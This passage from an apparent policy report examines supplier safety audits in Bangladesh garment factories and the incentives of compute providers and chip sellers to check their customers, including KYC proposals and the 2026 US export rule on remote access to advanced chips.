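Boudreau tested one part of the Alliance's work. In July 2013 the government began requiring factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess risks every quarter. Owners resisted, the state enforced the rule weakly, and few factories complied. The Alliance then decided to enforce it.

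In 2017 and 2018 Boudreau ran an experiment with 84 Alliance factories that employed nearly 92,000 people. She randomly chose 41 for immediate enforcement, and the other 43 waited until after the study. Because the Alliance introduced all its programmes in stages, the factories didn't know they were in an experiment. At each chosen factory, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from the committee for two days and approved an action plan. For six months the factory had to send proof of each required activity within two or three days, and repeated failures moved it towards suspension.

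The research team visited every factory before the programme and again about five and ten months later. At the five-month visit, the chosen factories differed from the others as follows.

| Outcome | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Physical safety and safety awareness | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic (62 factories) | Down 15% to 16% |
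| Injuries in the official register | Slightly up, mostly minor ones |
| Job satisfaction | Slightly down |
| Wages and employment | No detectable change |

Registered injuries rose while clinic visits fell, probably because workers and managers reported more injuries, not because work became more dangerous. A buyer that judged the programme by injury registers alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

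At ten months, after the intensive monitoring had ended, the gain in compliance remained. The chosen factories were still ahead on safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect on job satisfaction had become slightly positive, but it was significant only in well-managed factories.

Factories with better management practices accounted for most of the gains. Those with worse practices did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied. This fits the evidence from Nike that inspections work better alongside help running the factory. But Boudreau didn't assign management quality at random, and well-managed factories differ in other ways that could explain the result.

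Factories may also have told researchers what the Alliance wanted to hear. Boudreau (2024), in *Supplement to “Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law”*, notes that misreporting would bias the comparison only if the programme changed how truthfully factories reported. She tested for this and found no sign that it had distorted the results. An assessor who walked the production floor completed the checklist that drove most of the safety gain.

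The experiment is strong evidence that buyers acting together can make suppliers follow a law the state doesn't enforce. It is weaker evidence for pooling itself, because the waiting factories also faced the Alliance's building inspections and collective penalty. Boudreau measured the effect of adding close monitoring of one rule. She also couldn't test whether committees prevent deaths, because no worker died at any of the 84 factories during the study. The Alliance helped fund the study but had no right to review or block the paper.

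Boudreau also cites two studies relevant to the penalty. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) found that a failing grade from Gap's auditors improved a supplier's compliance if Gap threatened to cut orders. Alfaro-Ureña and co-authors (2021) found that when multinationals in Costa Rica enforced labour standards, affected suppliers lost sales and jobs but their workers earned more.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 as planned. Twenty-two of its 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon, which required suppliers to run a similar committee programme.

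### What pooling costs

When buyers replace several audits with one, they all depend on the same inspectors. If each audit finds 60% of violations and errors are independent, two separate audits both miss a violation 16% of the time, while a single joint audit misses it 40% of the time. Every buyer then relies on a report that omits the violation. The difference in miss rates is smaller if both teams would make the same mistake, such as accepting a forged certificate. *Social audit reform options* (Wodajo 2019) notes that audit reports are confidential, so outsiders can rarely correct them.

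Wrongful failures spread too. Suppose inspectors wrongly fail 5% of compliant factories, and a factory has two buyers.

| Scheme | Chance that a compliant factory loses at least one buyer | Chance that it loses both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Shared audits | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Joint audit | 5% | 5% |

Shared audits are the worst of the three arrangements for an honest factory, because it loses both buyers if either inspector wrongly fails it. A second inspection before any penalty would remove most of this risk, and the buyers can pay for it with the money they save by not duplicating audits. Deadlines for corrective action also help, since they give a factory with nothing to repair time to prove it.

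Even when the inspectors are right, losing every buyer at once can close a factory and put its workers out of work. A collective penalty therefore works best as a last resort, after repairs have failed. The Alliance largely used it this way, moving factories towards suspension in stages.

A collective penalty can also lead a factory to put more effort into hiding violations. Suppose the factory in the earlier example based on Plambeck and Taylor's model earns a margin of 50 from each of two buyers, one of which always audits. If only that buyer would leave when its audit found a violation, the factory has a 26% chance of complying. If both would leave, the factory has 100 at stake, puts all its money into hiding violations and never complies. Caro and colleagues leave hiding out of their model, so their case for collective penalties holds only where violations are hard to conceal. A cracked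 supporting column is much harder to hide from an engineer than unpaid overtime is from an auditor, which may be one reason pooled building inspections were a sensible place to start in Bangladesh.

Competition law limits what buyers can agree on. When rivals agree not to deal with a firm, lawyers call it a group boycott, and it can be illegal because the same agreement could push down prices or shut out a competitor. Buyers that pool audits therefore have good reason to keep prices out of the agreement. The Alliance had no rules on garment prices, according to Caro and colleagues, and the Accord said only that prices should make safety financially feasible.

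Agreeing on a common level of responsibility may lead firms to do less than they would if they competed, as happens in Schinkel and Treuren's model in *Corporate Social Responsibility*, where customers pay more for responsibly made products. Customers can't see a locked fire exit, so brands probably compete much less over fire safety than over, say, organic cotton, and agreeing on a fire safety standard should reduce their effort less.

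Buyers can lower the legal risk by sharing only the audit reports and deciding separately how to respond, but this weakens the penalty. If the factory with five buyers expects only two of them to leave after a bad report, it stands to lose 40 instead of 100, and the audit intensity needed to make it keep its exits open rises from 30% to 75%.

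## How does auditing change when the enforcer sells computing power?

A compute provider that drops a customer loses the customer's fees, while a buyer that drops a factory must find another one and perhaps pay more. Ending the contract therefore costs the provider more than it would cost most buyers. The customer can rent the same kind of chips from a rival, so it may lose little more than the time it takes to move its data.

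### When finding a breach costs money

Suppose a provider earns a margin of $200,000 a year from each customer. If a customer breaks a safety term and the breach comes to light, the provider loses $5 million in fines, damages and other business. If the provider finds the breach first, it ends the contract, which avoids the penalty but gives up the margin. Finding a breach is therefore worth

chance of exposure × $5,000,000 − $200,000

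If 2% of missed breaches come to light, the provider pays an average penalty of $100,000 per missed breach, half the $200,000 it would lose by ending the contract. A provider that found a breach would lose less by keeping quiet, so even free checks are worthless to it. If 10% come to light, the average penalty is $500,000, and finding a breach saves the provider $300,000. If one customer in a hundred is in breach, a check that never misses is then worth up to $3,000.

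| Chance that a missed breach comes to light | Value of finding one breach | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$100,000 | Nothing |
| 4% | $0 | Nothing |
| 5% | $50,000 | $500 |
| 10% | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| 20% | $800,000 | $8,000 |

Zhang's buyer kept a violating dye works because dropping it would have cost more than keeping it. Buyers face this problem with suppliers that are hard to replace, while a compute provider faces it with every profitable customer.

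The provider has more reason to check for breaches if it can stop the banned use and keep the customer. Suppose the banned use accounts for a fifth of the customer's spending. Ending only that use costs the provider $40,000 instead of $200,000, so even at a 2% chance of exposure, finding a breach is worth $60,000 and a check is worth up to $600.

If the provider is liable only for breaches it knew about, checking can only increase its liability, so its safest policy is not to look. US export guidance tries to prevent this among chip sellers. Exporters must investigate "red flags" and may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

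As in the inspection game, the enforcer's payoffs determine how often the other side breaks the terms. If a check costs the compute provider $1,500 and 10% of missed breaches come to light, the breach rate settles at 0.5%, where the provider neither gains nor loses by checking. If only 5% come to light, the breach rate settles at 3%. If 4% or less come to light, the provider never checks, and every customer that profits from a banned use can go ahead with it.

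The closest formal model, *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025), studies an online platform that connects users with firms, some of which harm them. If the firms can pay for all the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, making the platform liable for the remainder gives it a reason to charge more and to audit, which deters, detects and blocks harmful firms. A front company that rents chips to commit fraud will probably have no money left for its victims, so the case for liability seems to apply to compute providers too. The right amount of liability depends partly on whether an interaction requires the user's consent, and victims of a cyberattack from rented machines don't consent to it.

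### What competition between providers does

Price competition makes a provider more willing to drop a customer, because it loses less profit by doing so. If the margin on a customer is $50,000 instead of $200,000, finding a breach is worth losing that $50,000 even if only 2% of breaches come to light. In factory supply chains, low margins weakened enforcement because factories had less reason to fear losing an order.

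But checks also put off honest customers. Some won't want to hand over ownership documents or wait a week for approval when a rival asks only for a credit card. In the 10% case with the original margin, a check is worth $3,000, but the provider loses almost $2,000 per customer checked for each 1% of honest customers who leave. If about 1.5% leave, the checks aren't worth doing, even if they cost nothing to run.

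Customers who break the terms have the most reason to leave a provider that checks. Competition therefore spreads checks to more providers if exposure is likely, but otherwise it concentrates violators at one provider. Suppose ten providers each have 100 customers, including one in breach, and nine of the providers start checking. If their violators all move to the tenth provider, it will have 109 customers, ten of them in breach. If the chance of exposure is 10%, a check is now worth about $27,500 to that provider, so it will probably start checking too. If the chance is 2%, it earns an average of $100,000 a year from each violator after allowing for the penalty, so it welcomes them.

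In *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets*, Beard, Ford and Stern (2018) use a simple model of copyright piracy and similarly find that minimal liability for online intermediaries promotes the platforms that carry pirated works.

Rival providers also weaken a provider's threat to cut off a customer. Suppose a banned use is worth $150,000 to a customer, and moving to another provider costs $50,000. Even certain detection will not deter the customer, because it would still come out $100,000 ahead. If every provider would refuse the customer, and it would lose $1 million without computing power, an audit intensity of 15% is enough to deter it.

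### Restoring the incentive

A legal floor is a minimum set of checks that every provider must carry out. Suppose a regulator opens one customer file in ten and fines the provider $30,000 if the check is missing. Skipping a check then costs the provider $3,000 on average, so any check that costs less is worth doing, however unlikely a breach is to come to light. Honest customers also can't avoid the paperwork by switching providers, unless they switch to one abroad.

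The floor makes the provider the audited party, with the same weaknesses that factories showed. At a 2% chance of exposure, the provider wants a complete file but would still rather not find a breach, so it has an incentive to check badly. The regulator could repeat some of the checks, as engineers repeated a fifth of the pollution readings in Gujarat. Avellar and Grunewald propose a milder approach for chip exporters, in which accredited auditors would review the checks and the government would compare the files with shipping records to find customers with no file.

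Providers could instead agree on a shared standard. As long as everyone follows it, no provider gains an advantage by asking customers fewer questions. But when exposure is unlikely, a provider that quietly relaxes its checks gains $100,000 a year from each violator, so a voluntary standard needs some outside inspection.

Providers can share the cost of checking customers. If a customer uses three providers, a $3,000 check costs each of them $1,000. The customer also loses much more by failing if all three act on the result. However, each provider may still leave the work to the others, as buyers who share a factory do, and an honest customer who wrongly fails the shared check is refused by all three. Sharing information can also conflict with competition law. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that US antitrust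 agencies have accepted well-designed schemes for sharing information on cybersecurity threats, and they want similar guidance for compute. They also suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

The table compares supplier audits with checks on compute customers.

| Result for suppliers | For compute customers |
|---|---|
| The other side complies if a × L ≥ k | Holds, but L is mostly the cost of moving to a rival |
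| The enforcer's payoffs determine the violation rate | Holds, and each violation found costs the enforcer income |
| Announcing an audit rate deters violations | Holds, but the promise is harder to keep |
| Spare suppliers make the threat to leave more believable | Reversed, since spare providers help the customer |
| Withholding payment deters violations | Mostly fails, because the customer pays the provider |
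| More audits can lead to more hiding | Holds, since customers can split jobs or use front companies |

A provider could avoid the payment problem by taking a deposit that the customer forfeits after a proven breach. A deposit of $200,000 would replace the lost margin, so the provider would gain financially from finding a breach, whatever the chance of exposure. Customers would want an independent judge to decide what counts as a breach.

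Zhang advises auditing the least valuable supplier first. A compute provider that follows its own interest will do the same with its customers, checking the small ones and leaving the largest alone, although the largest can do the most with computing power. The main proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks instead start with the largest customers.

### The proposals for checking customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to carry out KYC checks on customers above a compute threshold. They would measure the threshold in the total number of calculations a customer buys, and suggested starting at roughly the amount that went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so few customers would have qualified. For these customers, a provider would have to:

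- identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25%, and check the answers against official registries;
- ask what the computing power is for and who else will use it;
- watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose;
- keep records, including records of refusals;
- report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government, such as those with unclear funding.

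The provider can work out the total from its bills:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and uses 40% of that speed. It performs about 3.5 × 10²³ calculations a day and reaches a threshold of 10²⁵ after about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach after about 14 and 23 days. If the customer hasn't completed the KYC checks by the time it reaches the threshold, the provider should cut off its access.

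In practice, they expect the provider to know much earlier, because chips are scarce enough that customers have to request thousands of them in advance, and orders of this size usually go through a sales team. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

A customer could still try to stay below the threshold by using three providers for ten days each. Each provider would see only about 35% of the threshold and give no warning, so Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer computes as well as the total. A customer with 10,000 connected chips would then stand out on its first day.

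A cloud provider has an advantage over a chip seller because it keeps the machines. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly sent servers to China, then set up dummies with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find. A cloud provider knows where its servers are and can switch off a customer's access.

Heim and colleagues set out four roles for providers. As securers, they protect AI models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store basic information about who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their activities match what they reported. As enforcers, they limit, slow or cut off access. Providers would not have to report everything to the government, and could often keep the records until an authority has legal grounds to request them.

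The proposal relies on providers being independent of their customers, and many aren't. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers this closely linked have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. If cutting off a customer also reduced the value of the provider's stake in it by $1 million, the chance of exposure above which the provider gains from finding breaches would rise from 4% to 24%. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on the closest partnerships and possibly licences for providers.

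The more recent *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC checks in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim would use the checks mainly to show the government who is using large amounts of compute, and would leave decisions about whom to refuse to later rules.

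According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. They consider how to check a possible future limit on how much compute foreign providers may sell to non-US customers. Providers would report each customer's total twice a year, and auditors would compare it with bills and usage logs. Providers would probably also need to share information, because a customer could spread its work among them. Without having tested either check, they judge that enhanced know-your-customer checks are moderately effective and that comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business is weak, because a front company can defeat it.

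### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues worked out what providers know from their privacy policies, public sources and interviews.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work probably runs slower |
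| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, but the work probably runs slower |
| Code, data and model settings | No | – |

A compute provider's most reliable information reveals the least about whether a customer is breaking safety terms. The provider can be almost certain that someone used 10,000 chips for a month, but it is much less certain who that was and doesn't know what they made. A careful violator will pay its bills on time and supply a plausible company name, so billing and identity records may not expose it.

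Providers can infer more from how the machines behave. During training, thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data from a cluster at MIT. In those tests, the researchers mostly produced the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware.

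Even that accuracy could produce mostly false alarms in daily use. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 jobs are of concern to a regulator, and the software misclassifies 5% of jobs of either kind. It would flag nine or ten of those jobs and about 50 harmless ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. A provider would have to ask the customer about a flagged job before reporting it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Ansari judges that billing records are usable now and that know-your-customer checks could be ready in the near term. Coordination among providers is the hard part, because a customer refused by one can divide its work among others.

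Companies that sell access to finished AI models can see customers' requests as well as their hours of use, but they may not keep records of those requests for long. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. If a journalist exposed a breach six months later, those logs would probably no longer exist. The platforms can trace a request to an account, but a full KYC check would also establish who owns the customer.

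Confidential computing may let a provider verify more without reading a customer's data. A protected area of the chip runs the customer's code out of the provider's view and issues proof of selected facts, such as that the developer ran a certain safety test. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these methods in commercial use. The provider also learns nothing more if a customer uses the protection without proving anything.

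### What banks have learned

Banks are the main precedent for KYC checks. US banks must verify customers and their beneficial owners, investigate higher-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. As Egan and Heim summarise it, the banks' experience supports the idea that the enforcer's incentives matter most.

From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply. This is one episode, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the model predicts such an increase when the chance of a penalty rises from almost nothing.

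Customers changed their behaviour too. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people began to split larger sums across days and accounts, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime. Developers could respond to any published compute threshold in the same way, though splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit because they want their chips close together with fast connections.

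Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. These estimates cover much more than KYC checks, and they don't measure how much crime the spending prevented. The US agency that enforces the rules had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024, so the private sector bears nearly all the cost, which is partly why governments find intermediaries attractive.

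Checks can cause legitimate customers to lose service. Suppose that investigating a flagged customer costs a provider $5,000. The investigation is worthwhile for a customer that brings in $200,000 a year, but if the customer brings in only $2,000, the provider saves money by closing the account without investigating. In banking, refusing whole groups of customers for this reason is called "de-risking". A high threshold for checks avoids most of this, because a customer spending millions on compute brings in enough revenue to justify an investigation.

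### Objections to checking compute customers

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, as finding that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud providers conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. It also questions whether large-scale monitoring of customers' activity would be legally and commercially viable.

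Egan and Heim argue that providers can check a compute threshold without reading customers' data, because they need only the number and type of chips and the hours used, which they already have. Heim and colleagues add that EU privacy law protects individuals much more than companies. These are good arguments about customers' data, but they are weaker for the identity checks, which would collect directors' names and beneficial owners' home addresses and dates of birth. Sending such details from Europe to the US is legally delicate, since the EU's top court has struck down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country instead.

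Compliance costs may also fall harder on small providers. A compliance department that costs $500,000 a year adds $10,000 per customer for a provider with 50 large customers, and the whole $500,000 for a provider with one. Egan and Heim answer that only the largest companies offer enough chips to reach their threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, that answer will be less convincing than it was in 2023, because they expected training compute to keep doubling every six to 12 months. Raising the threshold would keep the number of affected companies small, but more efficient methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly. Specialist firms that check customers for many providers would also spread the fixed cost.

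Strict rules in one country could drive customers abroad. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk and propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Heim and colleagues consider a "club" in which only countries with adequate checks may buy advanced chips. The club would work only while its members lead in making those chips, and it could hurt their chip industry. Governments may also disagree about AI rules. Nearly all of them oppose terrorist financing, but some may welcome AI companies looking for lighter rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes.

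The most serious objection is that the amount of compute is a poor guide to harm. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the worst uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. Using a finished model for a cyberattack may not stand out either, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*. A training threshold probably would not have revealed the Israeli ministry's use of Azure, which involved storing recordings and using existing AI services.

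Egan and Heim concede much of this. Their scheme is for the most powerful models, and they leave smaller dangerous ones to other safeguards because checking every customer closely would overwhelm providers with information. They suggest adding a light identity check for all cloud customers. This would give investigators a name to start from once a harm comes to light, and a customer who has given a real name has more to lose, though the check would not reveal what a small customer is doing.

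## What does the law require compute providers to know about their customers?

US law doesn't seem to impose a general duty on cloud companies to identify their customers, as it does on banks. Since 19 November 2026, however, companies that sell advanced AI chips to data centres outside the United States have had to find out who rents the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires this in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Federal Register document 2026-23529). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting around export limits by remotely using data centres in third countries.

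BIS works through the chip sellers because US officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre needs US chips, so the sellers can demand information from it.

### Earlier rules and proposals

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company operates elsewhere, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed. But Chinese companies still appeared free to rent the same chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably sent on to China illegally.

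In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run customer identification programmes, which is close to the light identity check that Egan and Heim had suggested. The i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud and hosting companies, responded in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Most of its members are small or medium-sized, so they would have had few customers over which to spread the cost. The department doesn't seem to have issued a final version.

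A year later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also controlled exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On 13 May 2025, two days before it was to take effect, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

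BIS also made KYC checks a condition for some chip sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, lets the agency consider applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The buyer must have KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and sales to China can't exceed half of the US volume. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy followed President Trump's announcement that he would allow such sales in return for a 25% fee to the government.

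### When a data centre's chips need a licence

Under the November rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

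Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 can do 989.5 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
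|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to depend on how many chips restricted companies can use, not how long they can use them. On that reading, a company could rent 757 H100s for years without exceeding the threshold, but would exceed it by renting 758 for a weekend. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in the earlier KYC example. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than those Egan and Heim wanted to check closely, but only if they have ties to the listed countries. It is also stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence.

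Linked data centres count as one if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in each of two cities and the sites work as one pool, the company has access to about 12.7 million TPP and the operator is over the threshold. If the sites work separately, each counts as 6.3 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. The linking rules don't combine the chips of a customer that rents 700 from each of several unrelated operators.

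The rule doesn't clearly settle whether to add up the computing power rented by several customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million.

The rule still applies when a restricted company gets computing power through an **intermediary**. BIS says in the preamble that the rule also covers data centre customers from other countries if they train AI models for restricted companies, take part in such training, or provide models to them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this passage, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. Suppose a Singapore software company rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a retailer in Shanghai. The software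 company isn't restricted, but the data centre is providing computing power for the retailer, so the chips need a licence. Providing models is the broadest of the three cases, since it could cover a developer that trains a model for its own business and later sells one Chinese company access to it.

**A change of use** can also require a licence. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later rents more than the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever holds the chips needs the licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Data centres that US companies run abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

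### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States because they haven't been exported, so it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered US providers, and its failure to become law leaves a larger gap now that BIS has restricted renting chips abroad.

Data centres may also provide computing power without a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social networks do. The seller or operator must report the arrangement to BIS. The customer must use the system only for recommendations, and systems that generate content don't qualify. This exception will be hard to police because a customer could train a language model on chips it rented for recommendations, and the billing records would look the same.

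Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a higher risk of chips reaching prohibited users there. Buyers in these countries that are headquartered in the US or have a US parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as requiring licences, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS is using location as a signal of risk, much as a factory buyer might audit old buildings more often than new ones.

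### What the seller must ask

To show that it lacks knowledge of a restricted use, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, which is wider than the headquarters test. A Dutch start-up in which a Beijing investor holds 10% probably isn't a restricted company, but the checks should still record the investor. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies with owners in listed countries, so the firms' accounts differ on a point that matters for many start-ups.

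A seller that ships chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would need one. In effect, BIS has written a flow-down clause into law. The seller questions the data centre, the data centre questions its customers, and the customers may have to question theirs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies may need to amend existing contracts to get this information.

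If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use. The seller can overcome this presumption by resolving the doubt before the sale.

### Why honest data centres answer

Without such a presumption, a seller can gain by not asking questions. Suppose 100 foreign data centres want chips, and 20 of them rent more than the threshold to restricted companies. The seller earns $5 million on each order. If it knowingly sells to one of the 20 without a licence and BIS can prove it, the seller pays $50 million. Suppose 30% of these sales are discovered, but BIS can prove knowledge in only a tenth of those cases because the seller didn't ask.

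If a data centre places an order without disclosing anything about its customers, the seller's average penalty is 20% × 30% × 10% × $50 million = $0.3 million. Compiling a proper KYC file would cost the data centre $500,000, so neither side has much reason to want one.

| Situation | Violators among silent data centres | Seller's average penalty per silent order |
|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 20% | $0.3 million |
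| Presumption, before anyone answers | 20% | $3 million |
| Presumption, after 75 honest data centres answer | 80% | $12 million |

The presumption of knowledge raises the seller's average penalty tenfold, because BIS no longer has to prove that the seller knew. The seller could still make money supplying a data centre that doesn't answer its questions, but it would want about $3 million more for the order. An honest data centre will therefore answer, since the documentation costs only $500,000 and avoids the surcharge.

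Once 75 of the 80 honest data centres have answered, 20 of the 25 still silent are violators. The average penalty is now $12 million, more than the seller earns, so it stops selling to the silent ones. As honest firms disclose, silence becomes stronger evidence against the rest, which economists call unravelling. The presumption is right about most silent data centres only after most of the honest ones have answered.

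A violator can also apply for a licence, and BIS considers applications case by case. This would suit a data centre whose Chinese customers use it for something harmless other than recommender systems, such as weather forecasting.

### Where the presumption may fail

The presumption penalizes customers who stay silent, so a violator's best response may be to lie. If 12 of the 20 violators produce false files, 12 of the 87 files that sellers receive are false. The chance of a violation is then still 14% among customers with clean files, compared with 20% among all customers. As with the forged documents in Karachi, a front company that fools the data centre will probably fool the chip seller too, since both rely on the same ownership papers.

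The seller has little reason to look harder, because a complete file protects it from the presumption and a closer look might lose it the sale. BIS could change this by rechecking a sample of files. It can impose a strong penalty by putting a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts US exports to that company. This works like a collective penalty, since every seller of US chips has to respond. If serving restricted companies earns a data centre an extra $10 million and losing access to US chips would cost it $100 million, a 10% chance of BIS catching the lie is enough to deter it. The chance would have to be higher if the data centre could buy similar chips elsewhere.

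Some honest data centres can't answer questions about their customers, perhaps because those customers are resellers that won't reveal their own customers, or because local privacy law forbids passing on the names of owners. These are the five honest data centres that stay silent in the example. They must find other evidence, apply for a licence or do without the chips. A large cloud company can afford lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may refuse any customer with complicated ownership, as some banks do.

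The hardest problem is tracking whom a data centre serves after the sale. A check before the contract reveals little about next year's customers, because a data centre can change them in a day, much as a factory can lock its exits after an inspector leaves. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that a party may have to act if it later learns that a data centre has begun serving restricted companies. A seller that never asks again probably won't learn this. The check works better for data centres that keep buying chips, because the seller asks again with each new order.

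### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

The rule applies to existing customers too. A data centre that already provides "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't define "significant" here or identify which prohibition the licence would lift, though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

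A data centre that misses the deadline may face future export restrictions. An operator that wants to buy next year's chips has a lot to lose from such restrictions, but one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out has less reason to identify itself by applying.

Chips already on their way when BIS published the rule could still arrive under the old rules if the shipment finished within 30 days.

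### Did the old rule already cover renting?

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. The 2023 rule requires a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says this phrase has always covered chips for a data centre in which such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

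The 50% test and the 12 million threshold cover different data centres. In the second column of the table, a single Chinese company rents all the chips.

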